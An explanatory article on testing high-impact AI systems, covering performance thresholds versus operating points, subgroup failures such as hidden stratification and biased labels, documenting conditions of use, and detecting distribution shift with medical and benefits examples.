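# Testing high-impact AI across subgroups and changing conditions: choosing performance thresholds and detecting drift

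## What is being tested, and why is one average score not enough?

High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A hospital may use it to decide which patients a specialist sees first, a lender to decide who gets a loan, and a benefits agency to decide whose claim to investigate. Before a system is used, evaluators run it on cases whose true outcome they know and count how often it was right. They usually report the result as a single figure for everyone in the test. A system can do well on that figure and still fail for some people, at some sites, or a year later when the cases have changed.

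### Which systems count as high-impact

The term "high-impact AI" comes from US federal policy. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget sent all federal agencies a memorandum numbered M-25-21 and titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on areas including civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical government services, and access to housing, credit, insurance, education or employment. The definition depends on the output's role in the decision, not on technical sophistication, so even a short formula fitted to past data can qualify. Systems that only follow rules written by people are excluded.

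The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for their actions, including diagnosing patients, informing bail or parole decisions, and deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the memorandum's definition of high-impact determines which of them need testing before deployment.

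The European Union's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, exam marking and asylum claims, and exempts a listed system only if it poses no significant risk of harm. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as worded in July 2026. South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, uses the American term "high-impact" but sets two conditions. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a system must be capable of significantly affecting life, safety or fundamental rights, and it must operate in a listed area, such as medical devices or loan assessment.

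All three regimes must decide how to treat a system whose output a person reviews before acting. The Office of Management and Budget allows a system to be classed as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the EU exemption can cover a system that does not materially influence the outcome, but never one that profiles people. The Korean reading is much narrower. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, describes the category as fully automated systems and reports that the government saw no domestic service in it when the act took effect.

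Even the American wording is open to interpretation. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised in August 2026 that AI for evaluating job applicants is in most instances not high-impact. The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result has supplied the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will clearly affect who gets the job, yet escapes the safeguards. The office's argument depends on the quality of the review. If officials mostly accept the recommendation, the tool's errors become the agency's errors, and an evaluator would look for them in the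 same way whatever the classification.

### What the tests measure

Suppose a screening tool gives each person a risk score for a disease and flags those with high scores for a follow-up examination. To test the tool, evaluators need a label for each person, meaning the true outcome or a reference judgement that they can compare with the tool's output. Here the label might be a biopsy result.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Evaluators already know who has the disease and calculate each figure within only one of these two groups, so neither figure depends directly on how common the disease is.

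A doctor looking at a flagged patient has a different concern: how likely is it that this person is ill? That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who do have the disease. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of everyone screened who has the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

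Suppose the tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 have the disease, with a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 438 of the 500 and wrongly flags 950 of the other 9,500. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is therefore 438 out of 1,388, or about 32%. In a town where only 100 people in 10,000 have the disease, the same tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags about 88 people who are ill and 990 who are healthy, so its positive predictive value drops to about 8%.

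A tool is well calibrated if, among people it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease, and likewise at other levels of risk. A tool can rank people correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. If every score is twice the true risk, the patients at highest risk still get the highest scores, but a doctor who treats anyone scoring above 10% will treat some people whose true risk is just over 5%.

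### Two meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" often causes confusion in this field because people use it for two unrelated things. An acceptance threshold is the minimum performance a system must show for the responsible body to approve it or keep it in use. For the screening tool, we assume this is a sensitivity of 85%. An operating point is the score above which the system flags a case. This setting does not guarantee any level of performance.

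Suppose the tool scores people from 0 to 100 and its operating point is 60, which produces the figures above. If the hospital lowers the operating point to 50, the tool might find 460 of the 500 people with the disease instead of 438, but wrongly flag 1,900 healthy people instead of 950. Sensitivity would rise to 92% and specificity would fall to 80%, while the acceptance threshold would stay at 85%.

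Confusing a tool's cut-off score with the minimum performance it must meet can lead to bad decisions. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 is tougher in one respect, because the tool will flag fewer healthy people, but it will also miss more of the sick and could fall below the 85% minimum for sensitivity. An official who hears only that a supplier has "raised the threshold" may think the tool now meets a tougher standard. A supplier could also reach 100% sensitivity by setting the cut-off so low that the tool flags everyone, so a minimum for sensitivity needs to be paired with a limit on wrongly flagged cases.

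The same operating point can also produce different results for different groups. A cutoff score of 60 may detect nearly all cases of a disease in one group of patients but a much smaller share in another, because the disease looks different in the second group, the developer had few such patients to learn from, or their clinic uses an older scanner.

### How a tool passes while a group fails

A subgroup is a part of the population or caseload whose results evaluators report separately. Evaluators can define it by personal traits such as age or sex, or by a medical condition, a site or a piece of equipment. For example, "women over 75" and "scans from the older machine" are both subgroups.

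Suppose that 400 of the 500 people with the disease belong to group A and 100 to group B. The tool finds 92% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B.

| | People with the disease | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 368 | 32 | 92% |
| Group B | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Everyone | 500 | 438 | 62 | 87.6% |

With an acceptance threshold of 85% for the overall figure, the tool passes. In group B it is 15 points short. A person with the disease in group B is nearly four times as likely to be among the missed as a person in group A, and group B, a fifth of the patients, accounts for almost half of the missed cases. (The percentages here stand for the tool's true performance. With only 100 cases, a real test would leave a margin of uncertainty around the 70%.)

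The overall figure is an average weighted by group size, 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 70%, so a small group has very little effect on it. If performance in group A stayed the same, the tool could find as few as 57 of the 100 people in group B and still score 85% overall. If it found every case in group A, it would need to find only 25 of the 100 in group B to reach the same score.

Other measures have the same weakness. For example, the tool might assign a 20% risk to 1,000 people, half from group A and half from group B. If 10% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B have the disease, then 200 of the 1,000 do, and calibration looks perfect overall. But the tool's estimate is twice the actual rate for group A and a third below it for group B.

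An average is still the right number for some purposes, such as estimating how many cases a health service will catch next year. But it cannot show that the tool reaches 85% for the patient in front of the doctor, although people tend to read it that way.

### When the cases change

Test results apply to the conditions in which the system was tested. A system's operating conditions are the settings, equipment, users and inputs for which it is meant to work, for example adults at a hospital clinic, on two named models of scanner, with a trained radiographer. EU law has a similar concept, the system's "intended purpose", which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes, according to the European Commission's guidance on classification. Under the Office of Management and Budget's definition in the American memorandum, a change of context or software is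 a "significant modification" if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data evaluators used to test a system and the data it receives in use. It can exist from the first day of use, such as when a hospital buys a tool that the developer tested in another country. Drift is distribution shift that develops after deployment. Specialists distinguish three kinds of shift, which cause different problems.

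In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose a bank launches a phone app and then receives many more loan applications from people in their twenties. An applicant with a given age, income and debt is as likely to repay as before, but the bank now sees more applicants whom its model may handle poorly.

Prevalence shift means that the share of cases with the outcome changes while their appearance stays the same. For example, a larger share of the people in a doctor's waiting room have flu in winter than in summer, but its symptoms are the same. Sensitivity and specificity should stay the same, but positive predictive value and calibration will change because the same cough is more likely to be flu in winter than in summer.

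Concept shift occurs when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome, for a reason other than a change in how common that outcome is. For example, if a government lowers the income limit for a housing benefit, some applications that qualified last year will no longer qualify. A model trained on last year's decisions will still recommend approving them, and the applications themselves may not look unusual.

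A shift is harmful only if it pushes performance below the acceptance threshold, so whether it is harmful depends partly on which measure the threshold uses. When the screening tool moved to the town with little disease, its positive predictive value fell from 32% to 8%. That is below a minimum positive predictive value of, say, 20%, but the shift doesn't affect whether the tool meets a minimum for sensitivity.

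A shift can be harmful even if the model and how well it works for either group stay the same. In the screening example, suppose that a year later the clinic again sees 500 people with the disease, but 200 of them now belong to group B. The tool still finds 92% of group A (276 of 300) and 70% of group B (140 of 200). Its overall sensitivity is therefore 416 of 500, or 83.2%, which fails the 85% threshold. If *b* is the share of group B among people with the disease, overall sensitivity is 92% − 22% × *b*, which drops below 85% once *b* exceeds about 32%. This is a covariate shift as long as a person with given inputs has the same chance of disease as before.

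Conversely, if group B shrank to 50 of the 500, the overall figure would rise to 89.8%, and a manager might report an improvement that no patient had experienced. Here *b* is group B's share of the people with the disease, not of everyone screened. If the disease became more common in group B, the group could push the average down even while remaining a fifth of the clinic's visitors.

An evaluator who had checked each group against the 85% minimum would have found the problem at the start, and the finding would still have held if the balance between the groups had changed. But group B's 70% is itself an average over ages, clinics and machines, so it can change when that mix does.

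Evaluators should therefore choose the subgroups and operating conditions first, then set a minimum performance level for each, and only then run the test. If they saw the results first, they could pick the groups that did well or a minimum that the system had already met. The evidence then goes for approval to the domain authority, the body or official responsible for the field of use, such as a medical regulator or an accountable agency official. Monitoring comes last and continues for as long as the system is in use. It needs the approved minimum as a reference for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

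## Which subgroups should be tested?

No imperfect system can meet a minimum in every possible subgroup, because anyone can define a group after the test as "the people it got wrong". *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and shows how quickly the number of groups grows when traits combine. Twenty yes-or-no traits give more than a million combinations. Evaluators therefore have to choose which groups to test and justify their choice.

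A subgroup is a candidate for testing if anti-discrimination law protects it, if evaluators know of a mechanism that could make the system fail for it, or if it is common where the system will operate but rare in the test data. Evaluators find other candidates only by searching the system's errors.

### Groups that evaluators can name in advance

Discrimination law in many countries covers traits such as sex, race, age and disability. Evaluators should test these groups even without a particular reason to expect failure, because a gap could make the system unlawful to use. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, describes a test by Glocker and colleagues on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They set the models to wrongly flag 20% of non-cases overall, then compared groups by the share of cases flagged minus the share of non-cases flagged. For pleural effusion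 (fluid around the lungs), performance on this measure was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For recognising an X-ray with no abnormality, it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women.

A known mechanism that could change a model's performance on a group is a stronger reason to test that group. Skin pigment absorbs light, so a camera or optical sensor receives a different signal from dark skin than from light skin. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another 2026 review, cites work by Benčević and colleagues on software that outlines skin lesions. The software scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference outline. Scanners can also affect performance. Manufacturers sharpen and smooth images differently, so the same lung can have a different texture on two machines. If most of the sick patients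 in the training data were scanned on one machine, a model may learn to treat that machine's texture as a sign of disease.

A published average can hide how well a system works for groups that are rare in the test data. For example, if a quarter of a clinic's patients are over 80 but only 2% of the test cases were, the average contains almost no information about them. Performance can also vary by location. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that AI systems were more accurate than clinicians (82.9% versus 77.3%) in the country or city where the systems were developed. Elsewhere, the systems scored 74.1% and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

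*An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) reports how a model performed at a second institution, both overall and by sex and age. The model uses an ordinary chest CT scan to detect patients whose heart pumps out less than half the blood in its main chamber with each beat. On 8,110 cases from the second institution, its AUROC was 0.762. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was lower within every sex and age group than overall, with highs of 0.758 for men in the split by sex and 0.752 for patients aged 65 and over in the split by age.

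Both of these best results are below the overall AUROC. The gaps are small and could be due to chance, but an overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC in every group. This is because it includes comparisons between patients from different groups, such as a sick man of 80 and a healthy woman of 40, and differences in age and sex alone can make such patients easier to tell apart. An evaluator who sees only the overall AUROC may therefore overestimate how well the model separates sick from healthy patients within any one group.

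The US regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes all these kinds of group in a non-binding draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers generally analyse results by:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity
- disease variables
- the clinical site that supplied the data
- the equipment that acquired the data, such as the brand of camera
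- conditions of use, including the user's skill level where relevant
- device configuration
- other confounding factors that may affect performance.

Most items on the list are not demographic. User skill, for example, is included because the same software may do well on images from an experienced operator and badly on those from a beginner. The draft calls for enough patients to prove performance in a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough, so a submission can include a subgroup result that is too uncertain to show how well the software works for those patients.

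### Disease subtypes that nobody recorded

A list of variables can include only groups that someone has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines failures in groups that the data did not identify. For example, a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model can perform well on the common kinds and poorly on a rare one.

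They first took a model that detected hip fractures with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and appearance. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These percentages imply that cervical fractures, an eighth of the total, accounted for about seven of the 12 the model missed.

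In the second, more serious case, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain was visible in 80% of the test cases. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, while the overall figure of 0.87 matched earlier published results. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone noticing the collapse.

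Both methods take an expert's time, and both can miss subtypes. An expert who labels subtypes in advance may not consider every one, and an expert who reads through errors may overlook a subtype that is too rare to form a visible pattern.

### Searching the errors automatically

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a computer search. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and images that it treats as similar get similar lists. They clustered these lists and compared the clusters with the most and the fewest errors. The method worked for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster. It failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, because metal implants, one of the known subtypes, were about equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

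*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason such searches can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. Those differences may still cause errors, but a search of the network's internal numbers may no longer find them.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, avoided relying on the tested model's own numbers. Their method has three steps:

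1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, converts each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. A statistical model groups images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same output from the tested model. One group might be "images of this kind, with a collapsed lung, that the model left unflagged". A setting controls how much weight the labels and outputs get relative to visual similarity.
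3. The method averages the embeddings in each group and picks the closest match from a list of phrases, which gives the group a description in words.

The researchers built 1,235 test settings, each with a known failing group. Domino found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the groups, evaluators can't treat an empty search as evidence that no group is failing. On everyday photographs, Domino did clearly worse when it used the tested model's own numbers instead of the separate model's. The gap was much smaller when the tested model relied on a misleading clue. This fits the earlier success with chest drains, because a model that relies on drains has to represent them.

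In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discovered groups are real. They added artificial marks to chest X-rays so that they knew where a model would fail, and a simplified version of Domino found the affected groups. They then applied it to unaltered images, forming the groups on one set and measuring accuracy on another. It consistently found groups of chest X-rays with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Splitting the same images by recorded traits revealed no group with accuracy that low. The results held when the search began from a different random starting point.

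Their most dramatic result, for skin lesions, is less convincing. The model was 5% accurate on one group of 738 images, but only 17 of those images showed cancer. The search also used the model's outputs, so it may have collected benign lesions that the model had flagged as malignant. When a disease is this rare, most flagged cases are false alarms even with a good model.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, applied a stricter test to a language model's errors. They listed properties of the questions in advance, such as length, and measured how much the error rate differed with and without each property. They then shuffled the properties among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. They counted a pattern as confirmed only if it stood out from the shuffled results and appeared again in questions they had set aside. The procedure confirmed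 six patterns in a test they had built to contain a known difficulty. It confirmed none on two public benchmarks, although an existing search tool had found groups with high error rates there. Those high error rates could still be real, because the samples were small and, in simulations, the procedure detected a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time.

Even when a discovered group is real, its errors may not come from a separate fault. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing one failing group of images also improved results on groups that overlapped with it. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes sharp group boundaries as sensitive to noise, and instead checks whether errors rise steadily as cases fit a description more closely. Evaluators should treat a discovered group as a hypothesis. An expert needs to identify what its members share. Evaluators can then label that feature in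 new cases and test those cases like any other subgroup.

### Auditing many overlapping groups

Searching images is difficult because nobody has recorded the relevant features. With records of traits such as age, sex and race, the difficulty is the number of combinations. Kearns and colleagues give an example of a system that approves Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, the approval rates are:

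| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate tests by race and by sex can find no difference even when a model performs worse for people of a particular race and sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and in their experiments standard machine learning methods produced similar gaps on real data.

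To find such groups without checking every combination, an auditor can train a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected traits alone. If this model predicts the decisions better than a constant guess, the traits it uses point to a group the system treats differently. To look for missed cases, the auditor limits the data to people who have the outcome. Kearns and colleagues proved, under assumptions then standard in complexity theory, that no fast method can always find the worst-treated group. In practice, they used ordinary regression to search groups defined by 18 traits.

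Their definition of a violation can miss large gaps for small groups. It multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, then compares the result with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of applicants passes even if the system rejects all its members and accepts nearly everyone else. The weighting prevents false alarms from tiny samples, but a small group that matters still needs its own test.

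Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a similar idea for risk scores, which they call multicalibration. They start with a family of groups, such as every group that a combination of four traits can define. The groups may overlap. A system is multicalibrated if, for every group *S* in the family and every score *v*,

|*v* − actual rate of the outcome among people in *S* with score *v*| ≤ *α*

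where *α* is a small tolerance. (The full definition ignores a small fraction of each group, because some scores apply to too few people.)

Suppose a lender gives everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same score, equal to the neighbourhood's average repayment rate. The score is calibrated for the neighbourhood but too low for residents with steady jobs. If the family of subgroups includes those residents, the system fails the test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a method that repeatedly corrects a system's scores until they are multicalibrated, without reducing overall accuracy.

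The multicalibration guarantee covers only bias that arises while a system learns from the data. If the recorded outcome is itself a biased measure, a system can be multicalibrated for that outcome and still treat people unfairly.

### When the label is biased

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that was widely used. The study linked the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 to their medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

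The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

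A subgroup test might not have caught this. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so an evaluator who compared its scores with actual costs for each race would have passed it. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with illness. Testing more patients or finer subgroups would not have helped, because the error was in the label.

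Evaluators therefore need to examine the label before choosing the groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a check of whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. If evaluators doubt that it is, they can repeat the subgroup test with a second label that is closer to what the decision is about, such as the number of chronic conditions. Outside medicine, a tool that predicts reoffending is usually trained on arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

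### Disputes over categories and personal data

Some critics object to testing by race at all. One respondent quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) calls race a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" and criticises its use as a proxy for other traits. The objection is persuasive for optical sensors, because pigment affects the signal, people of the same race vary widely in skin tone, and evaluators can measure skin tone directly. But Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap that came from unequal access to care, which measuring skin tone could easily have missed. Another respondent in the 2023 study warned that an organ failure score predicts deaths inaccurately by race, in a pattern likely to divert resources from Black patients. The best trait to record depends on the suspected cause of the gap. When the cause is unknown, it makes sense to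 record both the broad category, such as race, and the measured trait, such as skin tone.

There is a similar disagreement about whether to test combinations of traits. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later work by Kearns and colleagues, in which common methods for making systems fairer often met the limits for single traits but left large gaps for combinations. The argument against testing every combination is that the groups become too small. Splitting Obermeyer's 6,079 Black patients by sex, four age bands and three clinics would leave about 250 in each group, and far fewer with any particular disease. A reasonable compromise is to test single traits routinely and add a combination when an audit flags it or when two known causes of failure coincide, such as dark skin and an older sensor.

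These tests all require data on the traits, and many people have good reasons for not wanting an agency or lender to record their race or disability. Evaluators can reduce the risk by collecting the data only for a test sample and storing it separately from the system. The audit that Kearns and colleagues describe needs only the protected traits, the true outcome and the decision, so an auditor doesn't need to see the rest of a person's file.

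If demographic data are missing, the FDA's draft would have the manufacturer explain why, justify relying on the evidence without them, and show how it has controlled the resulting risks. An automated search for subgroups can find failures that a demographic test would miss, but it doesn't show whether the system works equally well for women and men. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes such a search for medical images with incomplete or missing patient records. The groups that Bissoto and colleagues discovered did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

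### Ranking the candidates

These four sources usually produce more groups than evaluators can test. They can rank the groups by how much harm an error would do, how plausible a failure is, and how many people it would affect. One simple rule is to grade harm and plausibility from 1 to 3, multiply the two grades, and break ties by the number of people affected. A plausibility of 3 means someone has measured the failure in a similar system. A 2 means there is a known mechanism or related evidence, or the group is rare in the test data. A 1 means there is no particular reason for concern.

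Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays and expects 300 cases a year. The case numbers and grades below are invented, and the groups overlap.

| Group | Harm of a missed case | Plausibility of failure | Score | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chest drain | 3 (untreated) | 3 (measured in a similar model) | 9 | 60 |
| Portable X-ray machine | 2 | 2 (different image texture) | 4 | 150 |
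| Women | 2 | 2 (gaps in related tasks) | 4 | 120 |
| Chest drain in place | 1 (already treated) | 1 (similar model did well) | 1 | 240 |

The untreated patients come first although they are the smallest group. If the hospital also multiplied by the number of cases, the portable machine would rank above them, with 600 points to 540. That might suit a planner trying to prevent the most errors on a fixed budget, but it would push small groups down the list however badly the system might fail them.

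If the law requires the hospital to check for differences between certain groups, such as women and men, it must do so however low they score. If a group near the top of the ranking has too few cases for a meaningful test, the evaluators should collect more cases or exclude the group from the system's approved use. They should also record which groups they left out and why, so that the domain authority can challenge the choice before approving the system.

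## Which operating conditions and shifts are foreseeable?

After choosing the subgroups, evaluators write down the conditions in which the system is meant to work and list the ways those conditions could change. They then test the system under as many of those changes as they can before anyone relies on it.

### Writing down the conditions of use

FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe who will use the device and with what training, where they will use it, which machines supply its inputs, and how much of the current work it takes over. Users include the technicians who install it and the administrators who decide how it fits into care. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the manufacturer should state who may do so and whether the change applies to one patient, one site or a whole network. The draft also warns that manufacturers and hospitals may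 use the same term differently. For example, a field labelled "sex" may hold sex at birth in the manufacturer's data and self-reported sex in the hospital's.

The description is useful only if someone can check it. For the hospital that wants to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, it might look like this:

| Condition | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Users | Emergency doctors who have completed a two-hour training session |
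| Sites | The emergency department and two wards, but not the outpatient clinic |
| Equipment | Two named X-ray machines, one fixed and one portable |
| Input quality | Frontal images that show both lungs completely |
| Workflow | The tool moves flagged images to the top of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18 and patients who have had a lung removed |

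Evaluators can collect test cases for each line, which they could not do for "trained staff in hospitals". The workflow also affects how much harm an error does. Here a missed collapse waits longer in the queue, but nobody would see it if the radiologist read only flagged images.

Makers of automated vehicles write a similar description, called the operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering body, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as types of road, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city when there is no snow. A medical device's intended use also covers its purpose, specifying the disease, the patients and the decision the device is for.

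Automated vehicles and medical devices also differ in who enforces the limits. A vehicle that drives with no human ready to take over has to detect that it is leaving its domain and bring itself to a safe stop. The limits of a medical device are often just text in a manual, and a busy clinic can exceed them without noticing. Software can enforce some of these limits. An X-ray file normally records the machine and the patient's age, so the tool could refuse an image from a machine the manual doesn't list, but it can't check whether the doctor attended the training.

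### When a quality filter discards the hard cases

Many image tools check the quality of each input and return no result if it is too poor. The FDA draft warns that some of the rejected images may be good-quality images of difficult cases. It describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. App A has a stricter filter than app B and appears more accurate because the difficult images it rejected do not count.

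Suppose 200 people with the disease try both apps:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the filter | 40 | 10 |
| Given a result | 160 | 190 |
| Found | 144 | 165 |
| Sensitivity among people given a result | 90% | 87% |
| Sensitivity if every rejected case counts as missed | 72% | 82.5% |

App A has the higher reported sensitivity but finds 21 fewer people. The draft recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis with all of them counted as errors. That is too harsh if a rejected patient takes another photo, so the conditions of use should state what happens to people who get no result. Evaluators should also compare rejection rates between subgroups, because a filter that rejects many photos of dark skin leaves those patients without a result but doesn't lower the reported accuracy.

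### Listing what could change

Evaluators can find foreseeable shifts by following a case from the person to the label and asking what could change at each step. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends drawing this path as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects.

The diagram depends on where the label comes from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the result and the look of the image, so evaluators should ask whether the disease could become more common or start to look different. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change with the image, so evaluators should ask whether the patients could change, or whether radiologists elsewhere draw outlines by different rules.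 New equipment can matter in both cases.

The same questions work outside medicine:

| Step | What could change | At a hospital | At a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Who arrives | A retirement home opens nearby | A factory closure brings many first-time claimants |
| Outcome | How common it is, or how it shows itself | A new virus causes an unfamiliar pneumonia | Fraudsters switch from false addresses to false employers |
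| Measurement | How a case becomes data | A new scanner produces sharper images | An online form replaces an interview |
| Label | How people decide the true answer | Trainees replace senior radiologists | The agency redefines an overpayment |
| Selection | Which cases enter the data | Only suspicious moles go for biopsy | Inspectors check only odd-looking claims |

The last row differs from the others because the data can misrepresent conditions that have not changed. Doctors biopsy only the moles that worry them, so a test based on biopsy results does not show how a model handles moles in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, warns that vendors' test sets may contain more obvious disease and better images than would be found in a screening programme.

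One decision can cause several shifts at once. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team develops a brain tumour model on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients. A clinic then uses it with ordinary scanners and younger patients. The clinic's images are less detailed, and its patients have different brain sizes and a different mix of tumours.

Some causes are also easier to correct for than others. If only the population changes, a good model should still work, provided its training data included people like those in the new population. Castro and colleagues see no general way to correct for changes in how the disease looks or in the rules labellers follow without strong assumptions about the change. Evaluators then need new cases, or new labels for old ones.

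Clinicians often know about such changes before data scientists do. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give them a checklist. Under changes in technology, for example, clinicians check whether new types of device now supply the model's data. In the paper's supplement, they recommend a governance committee that understands both the AI and its clinical use. Administrative changes can also hurt a model's performance. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes during the COVID-19 pandemic hurt models that had learned from the old ones.

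A shift can reasonably be called foreseeable if it is already scheduled, recurs regularly or has happened at a similar site. Examples include a planned scanner purchase, flu season and a revision of diagnosis codes. Few hospitals could have predicted when the pandemic would start, but hospitals could have listed "a new infection that resembles a familiar one" as a possible shift and considered how it would affect their models.

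### Testing at new sites

The most direct test is to run the system at a site its developer has never used. If a model has learned to treat one scanner's texture as a sign of disease, testing it at the hospitals that supplied its training data would not reveal the mistake. The FDA draft therefore recommends that test data generally come from sites other than those used for development. It describes a single site as generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

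Testing at three sites can expose a serious weakness, but it gives little idea of how much performance varies across hundreds of hospitals. Sites that volunteer for studies may also have better equipment and records than other hospitals. The history of one widely used model shows how much results can vary.

Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays, and 12% of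 those involved sepsis (its positive predictive value). Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how sepsis was labeled. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. A model that picks up signs of a doctor's suspicion does well under Epic's definition without giving the doctor new information.

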